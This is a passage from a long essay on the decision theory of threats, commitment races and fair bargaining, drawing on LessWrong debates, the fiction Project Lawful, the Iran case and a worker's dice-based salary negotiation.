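If you think the other driver will hold course with probability *p*, you expect 5 − 105*p* from holding course and −*p* from swerving. Holding course is better only when *p* is below 4.8%, so you have to be more than 95% sure that he will swerve. If you would lose only 10 in a crash, being about 65% sure would be enough. If both drivers are that confident, they will crash, even though each made the best choice given what he believed.

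### Why being updateless doesn't end the race

One response is that an updateless agent doesn't need to race to commit first, because it can wait, learn whatever it likes, and then do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those that overlook a fair compromise nobody had thought of yet. But two updateless agents may both refuse to let the other's demand influence their own. Each will then stick to its demand if it originally believed the other was likely enough to give in, and that belief may be wrong.

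In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto (2024) describes this as a trade-off. A driver who lets his choice depend on what the other driver does will avoid a crash, but he gives the other driver a way to control him. He can prevent this by ignoring what the other driver does, but then he may crash.

Soto argues that an agent gains no protection by learning everything before it decides which facts to act on. That decision would depend on what the agent had learned, so an opponent who could predict it would have the same power over the agent as before. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent learned, the agent is ignoring the information.

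Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this makes updateless agents sound afraid of knowledge. He wrote that an updateless agent reacts to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so learning the fact can't hurt it unless somebody accepts a loss to punish it specifically for knowing. Soto agreed with this description but thought the difficulty remained, because the past self has to decide which facts should change the agent's behaviour, and two agents who start with different beliefs may decide differently and end up in conflict.

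### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky has also replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If somebody insists on $6 out of $10, Yudkowsky applies the jellychip rule, and that person gains nothing by having committed earlier.

He also has a more general reason for optimism. He invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. He suggests the same doubt about whether these agents would have to race to grab $9 out of $10, especially when the reasoning ends with the less intelligent agent winning.

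DiGiovanni thinks this comparison hides an important difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can see that they should aim for mutual cooperation, and they only need a way to trust each other. In Chicken or the ultimatum game, they want different outcomes. Greater intelligence may help them find a way to trust each other, but it doesn't give them a reason to want the same outcome.

DiGiovanni also examines two conditions under which fair demands and measured refusals could solve the problem. The first is that nearly every capable agent adopts the same policy. A shared decision theory wouldn't guarantee this, because two agents can follow the same theory and still differ in how they model a situation or what evidence they notice about each other. The second is that your opponent looks at your policy and chooses the best response to it. But he may refuse to do this for the same reason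 you do, which is to avoid being exploited.

The chance of acceptance in Yudkowsky's rule gives the other player a reason to accept your idea of fairness. Soto points out that the other player could in turn punish you for having an idea of fairness too far from his own, which would give you a reason to accept his. Yudkowsky denies that intelligent agents would compete to think one level above each other. If he met somebody who did, he says, he would refuse every offer below $9, however sophisticated they were. Soto replies that this also hurts the person who refuses, and asks why most superintelligences should share Yudkowsky's sense of how to play.

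Kokotajlo conceded that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle all this well. He worries that the AI systems people actually build may not, at least early on. Wei Dai, whose 2009 proposal became UDT, has thought about the problem on and off since then and isn't sure it has a good solution even in theory. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory, even informally. The best anyone can do may be to try to win the races cleverly, or to combine racing with trading.

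Yudkowsky's 2013 method of compromise, in which both sides settle for deals that are a little worse for each, runs into a related difficulty. DiGiovanni imagines a friendly AI bargaining with a hostile one, Clippy, which is sure the friendly AI will back down and wouldn't much mind a fight. If Clippy agreed to use the method, a disastrous fight would be less likely and the friendly AI could risk demanding more, so Clippy declines. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have asked for if Clippy had declined, which may be hard.

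### Giving in some of the time

Samin extends Yudkowsky's method of accepting unfair offers only with some probability to threats in general. The target works out what the other side would get from a fair arrangement and gives in with a probability that leaves the threatener, on average, slightly less than that.

In Samin's game of Chicken, the fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth an average of 2 to each driver. If the other driver instead commits to holding course and you swerve with probability *p*, he expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is below 2 as long as *p* is below 97.1%. Samin therefore has you swerve 97% of the time. The aggressor then averages 1.85, less than he would have got from the coin toss. You average −3.97, which is about 3 worse than if you had always swerved but far better than crashing every time.

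The advantage over a flat refusal is clearest when some drivers are unresponsive. Assume responsive drivers hold course against anyone who always swerves, but they toss the coin with anyone they can't exploit. The last column shows how common unresponsive drivers can be before always swerving becomes the better choice.

| Your policy towards a committed driver | He expects | You expect | Largest tolerable share of unresponsive drivers |
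|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 5 | −1 | |
| Swerve 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 | 50% |
| Never swerve | −100 | −100 | 2.9% |

The same method gives a less strict rule for blackmail. In the earlier example, the blackmailer gains 1 if the target pays and loses 2 if he carries out the threat. If the target pays with a probability just under two thirds, the blackmailer's expected gain is slightly negative. A target who is threatened anyway then loses about 4 on average, instead of the 10 lost by refusing outright. This policy beats always paying as long as fewer than about a quarter of threateners are unresponsive, compared with a limit of one tenth for flat refusal.

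Samin's rule sometimes lets the target pay, unlike the absolute refusal that Keltham recommends when a robber demands someone's shoes. How often the target can safely pay depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. If the threatener would lose nothing, the target can never safely pay. In Mechanical Blackmail, where the blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 herself, the target can safely pay about 99.9% of the time. This makes refusal much less frightening, but Schwarz could still object to the one time in a thousand when the target accepts ruin instead of sending $1,000.

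### Unknown payoffs and rival ideas of fairness

To find the right probability, the target needs to know how much the threatener would mind carrying out the threat. Suppose the other driver would lose only 10 in a crash, while you would still lose 100. If you swerve 97% of the time, he gets 4.55 on average, so he does better by threatening you. To deter him, you can swerve at most 80% of the time, and you lose about 21 on average whenever he holds course anyway.

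A driver in Chicken normally wants to look as if he doesn't care about crashing. But if you follow Samin's rule, a driver who really doesn't care gains by pretending to dread a crash, because you will then swerve more often.

Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all. If the target knows a little about them, he can give in with a probability low enough that he is certain it won't reward the threat. But complete refusal is safe only when unresponsive threateners are rare, and a target who knows so little about the threatener can't easily judge whether they are.

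Honest disagreement about fairness causes a different kind of loss. The rule works well when the disagreement is moderate. If Ben thinks Ann deserves 5 and she asks for 6.67, he accepts almost three quarters of the time, which is much better than the war in Kokotajlo's example. But if two people each sincerely believe they deserve 80% of a pie, each accepts the other's demand less than a quarter of the time, and they lose most of what they could have shared.

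*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) shows how hard these solutions are to get right. It first argued that a superintelligent AI could escape outside influence by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself. Within days, its author found a possibly fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining, more modest claim was that the proposed method can stop a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

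### The rock that demands $9

Yudkowsky's simplest argument for refusal is that nobody threatens a rock, because it can't give in. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a rock to argue the opposite. Two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player uses logical decision theory (LDT).

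A causal decision theorist gets only $1 against the LDT agent, as in the ultimatum game. Two LDT agents can't average more than $5 each, since the game is symmetric. But a rock with "$9" painted on it gets $9, according to the post, because the LDT agent sees that the rock will never change its number and so names $1.

Under Samin's rule, however, an LDT agent that thinks $5 is fair would name $1 slightly less than five times in nine, and otherwise name a larger amount and get nothing. The rock then averages just under $5. The agent's own average falls from $1 to about 55 cents, a loss it accepts so that nobody gains by painting rocks.

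Accepting that loss makes sense only if somebody painted the rock to get $9. If the number got there by accident, the agent loses 45 cents without deterring anyone. A commenter made the same point to Samin using the example of a boulder rolling towards your car. You know nothing about the boulder's payoffs, so Samin's advice seems to be not to give in, but you should obviously swerve.

Samin answered that a natural boulder isn't a threat, because nobody made it roll to influence you. He would swerve for that boulder, but he wouldn't give in to someone who had turned himself into a boulder because he expected people to swerve. This reasonable distinction deals with threateners who become unresponsive because they expect to gain from it. In the terms of the earlier table, such a person is still responding to his targets' policy, so a policy of refusing him can discourage others from copying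 him.

But the target has to be able to tell the difference, and the commenter noted that threateners would gain by passing for part of nature. Another commenter suggested that threateners could send a boulder instead of becoming one. Companies arguably do something like this when they have customers complain to staff who have no authority to offer a refund.

The distinction also doesn't cover every unresponsive threatener. Some may have committed themselves long ago because they were mistaken about what targets are like. They did it to influence people, so under Samin's rule the target shouldn't reward them, but refusing can't undo their mistake, and the target still suffers for it.

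### What might tip the balance

Neither side thinks that threateners and targets are alike in every respect. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict, and he thinks extreme demands will be unusual because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He objects to people treating this as certain.

Threats also have side effects that ordinary deals don't. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, paying a blackmailer encourages others to try, so a victim who pays may lose much more than the demand. A threatener also loses the chance to trade with his victim later. Carrying out threats destroys value, so agents who don't yet know whether they will make or receive threats have a common interest in making threats harder.

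Retaliation can also help. In one of its examples, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. If she threatens everyone and always presses the button when they refuse, she profits as long as more than a third of her targets pay. If Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, then a refusal costs her $2,500 in total and she needs more than 71% of her targets to pay. But if she is unresponsive, retaliating costs Bob another $1,000.

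Kokotajlo has also come to think that the agents in his argument may be unusual. People don't start out as pure consequentialists, and they have inherited defences against exploitation, such as anger and ideas of fairness. Someone who expects to meet many such people has less reason to bully, because bullying them will mostly lead to fights. If AI systems acquire similar defences, bullying them will be risky too.

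Other features favour threateners. A threatener can pick the target that looks most likely to give in, and that target may have little ability to resist. Carrying out a threat often hurts the threatener much less than the victim, so a refuser can tolerate a smaller share of unresponsive threateners. In some circles, such as the mafia, carrying out a threat even earns respect. An agent with little to lose from conflict can also take risks that its victims can't.

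*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because a better predictor can see the other side's commitments and has to take them into account. This advantage could help either the target or the threatener. If an AI can read people perfectly but they can't read it, a person who is truly determined to refuse a threat can show it, and so can a person who is determined to carry one out, but the AI can't prove its own determination.

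Cooperation among targets may matter most. Threats are pointless in a population where everyone refuses and joins in punishing anyone who makes one. If a fifth of threateners are unresponsive, a refuser loses 2 and a payer loses 1, so nobody wants to be the first to refuse. If universal refusal cut that share to a twentieth, each person would lose only 0.5, and nobody would gain by going back to paying. All the targets would prefer that outcome, but until it is reached, each would do better by letting the others refuse first.

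## The view that refusal works only in a society built for it

Each target of a threat would rather let others refuse first, but dath ilan has somehow overcome this problem. Many readers of *Project Lawful* have concluded that this is why dath ilan's rule of refusing threats works, and that someone living among people who give in has much less reason to follow it.

### From a newcomer's mistake to a premise of the plot

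In 2022 a LessWrong user called Dweomite, who had just reached Keltham's argument about the robber and the shoes, commented on *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* that the argument was a mistake. In Dweomite's view, Keltham had spent his life in a place where serious people had worked to create an equilibrium in which fighting the robber made sense. He then landed in a world without that equilibrium and didn't notice, partly because the cultures differed and partly because people were lying to him. Dweomite didn't believe that giving in to threats is irrational in general, though deciding when to give in takes more than comparing a broken arm with a pair of shoes.

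After reading much further, Dweomite came back to say that refusing threats was a considered philosophical position and rather important to the plot. The story still hadn't explained it in full, but it had a thread set aside for the explanation, which was promised "eventually". Another user, Said Achmiz, had often thought that the story's apparent lessons were wrong, and the characters' arguments for them tended to strengthen that impression.

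The plot depends on the rule. Some of Golarion's gods could destroy the world, but they all understand decision theory, so none of them can extort anything by threatening to do it. They compromise only with someone who would actually prefer destruction to the way things are, and they can check this. Keltham would prefer it, because of Hell. He eventually becomes a minor god, uses physics that nobody else in Golarion knows to build weapons that could destroy the world, and gets the other gods to shut Hell down.

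Gods who can check one another's preferences are an unusual society too. They can't bluff one another, and a god who would refuse a threat can count on the others knowing it. Golarion's mortals can't count on that, and they obey threats all the time. The blogger L Rudolf L, who reviewed the story at length in December 2024, said in the discussion afterwards that Yudkowsky had tuned the divine setting quite finely to make functional decision theory (FDT) matter. However coherent the story is, the success of refusal in a world like that is weak evidence that it would work in ours.

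### How dath ilan makes threats fail

With the earlier figures, a blackmailer gains 1 from each victim who pays and loses 2 on each who refuses. If he can't tell them apart, he breaks even when two thirds of his victims pay, so dath ilan doesn't need everyone to refuse. If 30% of its people would secretly give in, a blackmailer who picked victims at random would lose an average of 1.1 per threat, and he would have to leave everyone alone, including the secret payers. In a country where 90% pay, he would gain an average of 0.7 per threat. A dath ilani who moved there would lose 10 every time someone threatened him, and his refusals would hardly affect how often that happened.

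The larger the demand, the fewer victims need to pay for the blackmailer to break even. If he asks for 8 instead of 1, and still spends only 2 on carrying out the threat, he breaks even when a fifth of his victims pay. If he asks for 98 and threatens something worse at the same cost, one in fifty is enough. People are presumably most likely to give in when the stakes are highest, which is also when dath ilan can tolerate the fewest exceptions.

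Another weakness is that self-interest alone won't keep people refusing. A secret payer in dath ilan is as safe as his neighbors, and if a stray threat does reach him, he loses 1 where they would lose 10. One commenter, who took the rule to be about coordinated societies rather than individuals, saw that such a society would have to protect its reputation from its own members. Somebody who wanted to live on a farm far from help might first have to renounce his citizenship in public. Or dath ilan might announce that it would kill any family it caught giving in. The second idea fits badly with dath ilani law, because killing the family would serve only to frighten others.

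Dath ilan relies on upbringing instead. *Dath Ilan*, a LessWrong encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky and Ravid, lists some of the conditions that shape it. Ordinary schooling includes training in rationality. The average IQ would be 143 on Earth's scale, after the government spent generations subsidizing what it calls "heritage optimization". A single government rules the whole planet, so there are no foreign states to make threats. Because dath ilan has hidden its history, its people have few examples of a threat succeeding. Dath ilani characters who end up elsewhere at first know little about less coordinated societies.

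Even so, the government's designers don't seem to have thought upbringing was enough. One of dath ilan's basic laws forbids anyone to threaten children into unpaid labor. Each adult gives his vote to a Delegate and can take it back immediately, but has to wait 60 days before adding someone new to his list of choices. The delay is partly meant to stop voters from easily bullying a Delegate by switching their votes for a day.

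The head of the military has a similar protection. He answers partly to a Keeper, a member of an order trained far more rigorously in rationality than other people. If the Chief Executive and the legislature order him to crush all resistance and he refuses, the Keeper can stop them from firing him or cutting his pay.

A Delegate who really ignored threats wouldn't need the 60-day delay, and a general who ignored them wouldn't need the Keeper. These rules make more sense if dath ilani officials might give in, and if the law is meant to leave others with little to threaten them with.

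### A noble lie

One commenter goes further and thinks the rule, as dath ilani state it, is false. In this reading, the characters sincerely believe that they don't give in to threats, but this belief is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, partly an aspiration and partly a noble lie of the kind adults tell children. (Another of Yudkowsky's dath ilan stories is titled *Lies Told to Children*.) Children learn an idealized game theory in which everyone defies threats. They grow up defying threats by reflex and expecting their own threats to fail, so they rarely make any, and the average dath ilani never sees the belief tested.

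People who think carefully about the subject would realize that threats can sometimes work. They would also realize that it is antisocial to spread the idea, and would keep quiet.

The commenter's main evidence is the suicide of the Head Keeper. Dath ilani preserve everybody's brain at death. They take this so seriously that a murderer can call in a government service to remove and freeze the victim's head, and its staff are sworn not to report him. Destroying your own brain is about the most extreme thing a dath ilani can do. If people listened to anyone who did it to prove a point, others would have a horrible incentive to do the same. The sensible policy is to ignore it, and any sensible person would foresee this, so nobody should ever try it.

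The Head Keeper tries it, and the government drops the sensible policy and takes her seriously. She knew things about human psychology that its members didn't, and had predicted their reaction correctly.

This episode is good evidence that dath ilani abandon their game theory under enough pressure, but it isn't quite evidence that they give in to threats. The Head Keeper doesn't offer to spare anyone in exchange for compliance, and by the time the government reacts she has nothing left to threaten it with. She has given up a great deal, which gives the government reason to believe that she meant what she said. A government might reasonably change its beliefs in response and still refuse a blackmailer. The episode does undermine the claim that dath ilani always ignore an act when responding would encourage more of the same, and the rule about threats rests on that claim.

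The commenter's second example is Peranza, one of the Chelish researchers who work with Keltham. She may rationally decide not to break, but in the version of events where things go badly, Hell can still shatter her beyond repair. Peranza grew up in Cheliax, so her case shows a limit of human beings more than a flaw in dath ilani schooling. Someone whom torture has destroyed hasn't chosen to comply, but a torturer may not care about the difference if he gets what he wants either way, so a policy of refusal deters him only if his victim can carry it out.

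If the noble-lie reading is right, dath ilan also breaks its own maxim that nobody should design a Civilization which would stop working if people behaved more rationally. The protection would weaken as more people worked out that threats sometimes succeed. The self-fulfilling prophecy doesn't have this problem. If each person refuses because they correctly expect nearly everyone else to refuse, nobody has to believe anything false, though the word "never" might still need a lie to support it.

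The commenter adds that dath ilani characters learn quickly after leaving home. Keltham has little trouble understanding how force and threats work in Golarion once he is familiar with the place, and Thellim, a dath ilani who ends up on Earth in another story, presumably pays her taxes.

### Whether the story claims a theorem

In his lectures, Keltham ranks the theory of cooperation below logic, probability and utility theory. He is very confident that those three will hold in Golarion, because he thinks mathematics singles them out. Coordination comes fourth, as a principle "less beautiful in its mathematics than the first three" but important in practice.

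One reader thought the story should be more explicit about an assumption it makes here. In dath ilan, people seem to have proved theorems showing that sufficiently intelligent agents can coordinate. An author could likewise write a good story set in a world where somebody has proved that P = NP, so that codes which depend on hard computations become easy to break, while being fairly sure that P and NP are different.

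It isn't clear which decision theory the dath ilani use. Yudkowsky and Ravid describe it as what people on Earth call logical or functional decision theory (FDT), and it is the standard theory on dath ilan. But a reader commenting on the essay *Iran and FDT* insists that the dath ilani theory is different from FDT. Under FDT, you should refuse only when the other side predicts you well enough and acts on the prediction, which in this reader's view almost never happens. The rule in the story has no such condition, and the story doesn't fully explain it.

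Both descriptions could be right about different things. In a society where people predict one another well, nearly all refuse threats, and know that the others refuse, an FDT agent would find that refusing is almost always the better policy. A teacher there could simplify this to a rule of never giving in, and the rule would seldom mislead a child. The same agent would give different advice in Golarion.

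L Rudolf L admired the philosophy in *Project Lawful* but stopped well short of calling it proved. He called Yudkowsky the most important philosopher of the century so far, and the story the most explicit statement of the philosophy. He sees the same form of argument throughout the story, which is to list some properties that common sense demands of a solution, show that only one solution has them all, and conclude that anyone who does something else will sometimes be obviously foolish. This works for dividing gains by the Shapley value, though a commenter pointed out that agents can coherently reject the assumptions behind it.

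L Rudolf L thinks coordination has no single theorem of this kind, and he suspects that nobody has worked out the mathematics that would separate a deterrent from a threat. He considers FDT a good idea that its inventors haven't fully specified. On commitment races, he finds that Yudkowsky mostly falls back on the conviction that smart enough agents must have some way to avoid destroying each other. He concludes that the philosophy, despite its claim to something close to mathematical correctness, is more of a worldview. Looking back on the review, he compared the philosophy to a theory in macroeconomics, which sometimes gives coherent predictions but doesn't let you calculate the answer mechanically.

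### Five dollars or the universe

Some readers think the rule gives absurd advice even to a whole society. In one reader's example, aliens threaten to destroy the universe unless they are paid $5, and dath ilan would refuse and let the universe be destroyed. The reader objects that people, particularly those in power, do worse than these aliens all the time, and that if everyone answered with mutual destruction, no humans would be left.

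One respondent in the same discussion concedes that individuals can't realistically live by the rule, and will sometimes give in or threaten others by accident. But the respondent argues that institutions can do better, because they can adopt a policy such as not negotiating with terrorists and make sure everybody knows about it. Refusal also needn't mean destruction. Companies could agree to stop paying criminals who lock up their computers, and accept higher losses now because they expect attacks to become less profitable and losses to fall.

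The answer is less convincing about the aliens. The argument is that an irrational being with the power to destroy the universe will probably do so sooner or later, so the dath ilani may as well stick to their policy for the sake of the rational beings they deal with. But even if paying $5 only lowered the chance of destruction from 100% to 99%, almost anyone would think it worth the money. Refusal makes sense only if paying would bring enough new threateners to outweigh that benefit, and truly irrational aliens may not be watching what happened to the last ones.

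Institutions have an advantage over individuals because the official who refuses a ransom usually isn't the hostage, though hostages and their families might disagree with the policy. An institution can also outlast its members, so it has longer to benefit from a reputation for refusing.

*Iran and FDT*, an essay written during a war between Iran and the United States, examines Iran, which its author considers the closest real example of a state that never gives in. This policy has hurt Iran. Decades of sanctions and bombing have ruined its economy, many of its richest and best-educated citizens have left, and it depends on allies who resemble organized crime.

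According to the essay, this is partly because American governments change every four or eight years, and a new one can persuade itself that Iran will give in this time, so Iran loses some of its hard-won reputation. Iran's policy also grew out of the revolution and the memory of the 1953 coup rather than calculation, and the ruling faction might not survive being seen to submit. Iran's opponents also have real interests at stake in its nuclear program and its regional allies, so calling those opponents blackmailers is too simple.

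I think the point about changing governments is the best of the three, because a refuser needs opponents who learn and remember. The second is weaker, since a government that can't back down should deter threats as well as one that refuses because of decision theory. The essay does mention a drawback, though. If Iran's domestic politics make it stubborn, foreigners have a reason to try to change them.

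It is hard to judge how much Iran has lost by refusing. The essay compares it with an imagined Iran that hired lobbyists and followed China under Deng Xiaoping, looking harmless until it had become powerful, but nobody can check how that Iran would have done. Still, the real Iran fairly closely resembles the dath ilani who moves to a country where most people give in to threats. It suffers the consequences of refusing in a world where other states often make concessions, so threatening states in general is still worthwhile.

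### Rolling a die at work

There is little evidence that the story has changed how anyone behaves. A commenter on *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* offered $300 for a well-received attempt to turn the story's lessons into essays, but later lost enthusiasm, partly because they had seen so little sign that such fiction makes people more rational. At least one reader, however, has tried the jellychip rule on an employer.

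Kennedy, in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay that was online by May 2023, describes a year-end review at a financial technology company. Kennedy wanted an accurate grade, and worried that the boss might give the better grades and raises to weaker employees who seemed more likely to quit. So Kennedy gave the boss a schedule in advance:

| Grade | Chance of staying |
|---|---|
| Highest | 100% |
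| Average | 90% |
| Below average | 70% |
| Performance improvement plan | 50% |

The grade came back average. Kennedy rolled a ten-sided die, got a 6, and stayed.

Suppose the company gains $50,000 a year from employing Kennedy at the highest grade. Marking Kennedy down to average saves some money on the raise but creates a 10% chance of losing the whole gain, so the company comes out ahead only if it saves more than about $5,600. For a below-average grade, it would have to save more than about $21,400. The schedule might well discourage a boss from cutting a raise by a few thousand dollars.

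Unlike the jellychip rule, under which a child always accepts a fair offer, Kennedy's schedule starts from the highest grade rather than the fair one. If Kennedy's work really was average, a boss who honestly said so still faced a one in ten chance of a resignation. Kennedy pointed out that a 90% chance of staying was better than is usual in the industry, but then the boss could take the schedule as a forecast of ordinary turnover and had little reason to change the grade.

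The boss also had to trust Kennedy about the die roll. Kennedy rolled in private, because the company would have learned from a bad roll that a job hunt was coming. Kennedy offered a cryptographic method of proving that the random number was honest, but the company didn't think it necessary. We can't learn much from a single roll that came up "stay". A low roll would have been the real test, because Kennedy would have had to leave a good job over an average grade.

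Commenters liked the idea but did not fully trust it. One argued that flatly refusing anything below a fair offer gives the other side just as much reason to be fair, while publishing a probability of accepting less tempts an over-optimistic boss to make a low offer and hope to get lucky. Another imagined having to explain a breakup by saying that they had rolled a twenty-sided die because of the snoring and got a 2.

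A third commenter admitted rolling their eyes on learning that Kennedy worked in financial risk management, where he ran the company's risk analytics team. His superiors all worked with probabilities for a living, so they could take the schedule as he meant it. In most other jobs, the commenter warned, colleagues would probably see him as someone who plays nasty games when he doesn't get his way, and they would quietly retaliate.

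## What separates a threat from a hard bargain

Kennedy's boss could have read the schedule of resignation odds as a threat or as a plain forecast. A car seller faces the same doubt when a buyer says he will walk away unless the price comes down. Dath ilan's rule of refusing threats is useful only if people can tell threats from hard bargains. Otherwise they will either refuse ordinary deals, such as a car sale, or pay every blackmailer.

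*Project Lawful* has a test of its own, and Keltham spends the last part of the story trying to pass it.

### Destroying Creation as a best alternative

By then Keltham knows that devils torture people until some of them become living paving stones, and he would rather destroy Creation than leave it that way. He believes that people who die completely in one universe mostly continue in another, as he did after the plane crash, and he expects most of those places to be better than Hell. Pharasma and the other ancient gods would presumably rather keep Creation, and they could offer to change it.

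Under the story's decision theory, Keltham's ultimatum, "End Hell or I destroy everything," isn't a threat if destroying Creation is his best alternative and he would do it anyway. The gods ignore threats, and this sounds like one, but in that case they can only let him do it or offer him something he likes better.

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. They put the end of Creation at 0 for everyone.

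| Outcome | Keltham | Pharasma | Carissa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation stays as it is | −10 | 14 | 100 |
| Creation ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hell ends and nothing else changes | 1 | 11 | 110 |
| Hell ends and the gods stop holding mortals back | 6 | 6 | 115 |

Keltham gains 10 by ending Creation, so he has a reason to do it even if Pharasma never answers him.

In *the meeting of their minds*, a late thread, Keltham worries about how Pharasma will see this. He and Carissa have used magic to become far more intelligent than any human, and they are reading each other's thoughts. He always makes himself plan as if Pharasma will refuse every demand, so that he only has to decide which universes he would then want to destroy. Carissa warns that if he asks for too much, he will probably lose everything. He answers that if the chance of a refusal changes what he demands, he is already making a mistake.

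### Why he won't dull his grief

Keltham doesn't want to kill trillions of people, and the thought of it hurts him. He has deliberately done nothing to make it hurt less.

Part of his reasoning applies to any agent. If he minded destroying Creation less, he would be ready to do it in more circumstances, including some where it would go against his present values, for instance if Creation turned out not to be what it seems. A coherent agent therefore almost never changes what it wants.

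Keltham suspects that his old self might have flinched at the last moment. His old self might also have believed, deep down, that Pharasma would give in to a tougher Keltham, who then wouldn't have to go through with it. In that case, he would have been toughening himself to get concessions.

Suppose that Keltham, because of his grief, values the end of Creation at −12 and leaving it alone at −10. If he removes the grief, he values the end of Creation at 0 and can honestly tell the gods that he prefers it. But he may have acquired that preference because he expected them to give in. Schwarz suggests a similar change when he advises giving a blackmail victim enough pride to prefer the harm to the payment.

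Keltham left the emotions in place. He didn't brood on purpose, and he kept looking for alternatives. He has since learned to think about the subject without feeling the pain, but he intends to feel it again when he makes his final decision and becomes a god. He also refuses to rebuild himself as a happier person, because that person might be too different from the one who originally had reasons to destroy the world.

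### How Carissa's help could make it extortion

Carissa would much rather have Creation with Hell in it than no Creation at all. If she helps Keltham because she expects Pharasma to yield, the prospect of destroying Creation is useful to her only as pressure, since carrying it out would leave her 100 worse off. Keltham fears that Pharasma would see Carissa behind the plan and dismiss all of it as her threat.

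He therefore tried to buy her magical help before telling her what it was for. He also wanted to deal honestly with a woman he loved, which meant giving her some warning. He later thinks his mistake was trying to do both, and that he certainly failed to keep her unaware.

Carissa has a reason of her own to accept some risk. She doubts that Creation can last forever with Hell in it, because even if the gods crushed Keltham, somebody like him would come along later. This makes her help look less like extortion, but she still gains only if Hell ends and Creation survives, so a strict god might still count it as extortion.

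She also notices that somebody else could have made Keltham into a threat, even if his preferences were sincere and he had not altered them himself. He landed in Cheliax, whose lies and cruelty made him more willing to destroy the world. If gods who wanted Hell reformed had chosen where he landed, they would have been making what she calls a threat by proxy. She concludes that someone other than those gods must have chosen it, and wants to know who.

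The clearest small example in the thread involves Carissa's family, whom Keltham plans to put on an ark that might survive the end of Creation. Carissa is inclined to leave them behind, partly because she fears that saving people he knows will make him more willing to go ahead. Keltham calls this "threatish" because she would be making the outcome worse for him than he could otherwise make it, in the hope of changing his decision. He might agree to leave them behind if she insisted, but he would refuse to let that influence his decision.

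### An offer of 4

Carissa wants Keltham to agree that ending Hell would be enough, but he refuses. He compares himself to a passing alien who has found a lot of matter in an unpleasant state and has already put work into destroying it. He isn't interested in calculating the most miserable world he would tolerate so that somebody can offer him exactly that. He also compares the negotiation to an ultimatum game in which her feelings might bring him down to 4 but never to 0.01, because he thinks people who accept tiny shares are never offered anything else, however high the stakes.

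If Pharasma offers to end Hell and nothing more, Keltham's best alternative no longer justifies destroying Creation, because accepting is worth 1 to him and destruction is worth 0. Destroying it would leave him worse off by 1 and her by 11, and his only reason to insist on it is that she might have offered more. If 6 each is the fair split, the jellychip rule would have him accept slightly less than 6/11 of the time and destroy Creation about 46% of the time.

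Carissa says that if Keltham kills everyone after Pharasma has agreed to end Hell, he can't "hide behind Hell", because he would be doing it over the size of his share. Keltham asks why the gods wouldn't then demand everything she is willing to give up. They might order him to wipe out Golarion because it is the one place where mortals could build a civilization that the gods can't foresee and suppress. Carissa would accept even that to end Hell.

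Keltham uses his best alternative to explain why he can make demands at all, and fairness to explain how much he can demand. Someone can accept the first explanation and still reject the second, as Carissa does.

Keltham thinks the gods have no right to complain. Long ago some of them joined forces to seal away Rovagug, a being that would have devoured everything. He guesses that each god took part on the understanding that it would continue to find Creation better than nothing by a fair margin. Mortals had no say because they couldn't destroy Creation. Keltham will now be able to, so he expects a say.

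Carissa rejects the comparison between Keltham and a god who said, "I'll help with Rovagug if you do this for me." The god was offering help, while Keltham is offering not to destroy the world. She would happily back him if he told the gods that he and his allies would stop trading with them, or even that they were in a low-level war.

Keltham and Carissa don't settle the matter. Keltham says that putting Carissa in charge of Hell might be enough if it allowed mortal societies to flourish. Carissa can imagine eventually forgiving him for insisting that people be free to leave Creation, but not for his other demands. Hell shuts down by the end of the story, and TV Tropes reports that Keltham, Carissa and Pilar, another of the project's researchers, all become gods.

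### Harm that also costs the threatener

By the definition in Philip Straffin's textbook *Game Theory and Strategy*, Alice threatens Bob when she says she will respond to something he does with an act that hurts them both. If the act would benefit her, Bob would expect it anyway, and she could only promise not to do it.

This gives sensible results in many business cases. Suppose a company tells a supplier that it will stop buying unless prices fall by 5%. If the company has found a competitor who charges 5% less, leaving is in its interest, and the supplier is glad of the warning. If there is no such competitor, leaving would hurt both of them, and the message is a threat. One LessWrong commenter's explanation suggests asking whether the target would have been better off unable to hear the message. Such a target would miss a useful warning, but nobody would bother to threaten them.

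Eviction is usually a warning too, because a landlord whose tenant has stopped paying $1,000 a month gains by replacing him with someone who will pay. But suppose nobody else would pay more than $1,000, and the landlord demands $1,250 from a reliable tenant because the tenant would find it a nuisance to move. This demand is a threat, since evicting the tenant would leave the flat empty for a while and earn the landlord nothing extra.

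Taxes are an awkward case. A state benefits from seizing the $5,000 somebody owes, but not from spending $40,000 to jail him, so the prison sentence is a threat by Straffin's definition.

L Rudolf L gives the example of President Eisenhower's nuclear guarantee of West Berlin. The city was deep inside East Germany, and Western troops couldn't have held it for long. A nuclear war over it would have been a catastrophe for Americans too, so Eisenhower was in the same position as Kavka's country that intends to retaliate. Soviet leaders who followed dath ilan's rule would have ignored the guarantee and taken the city. However, in November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops, so the Americans could say they were the ones refusing to give in.

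The definition gives its most surprising result when bandits would rather kill the farmers than leave empty-handed. Suppose the bandits get 5 if the farmers hand over their grain, 1 if they kill the farmers, and 0 if they leave. Killing farmers who refuse is then in the bandits' own interest, so warning that they will do it isn't a threat under the definition, and the farmers seem to have no strategic reason to resist.

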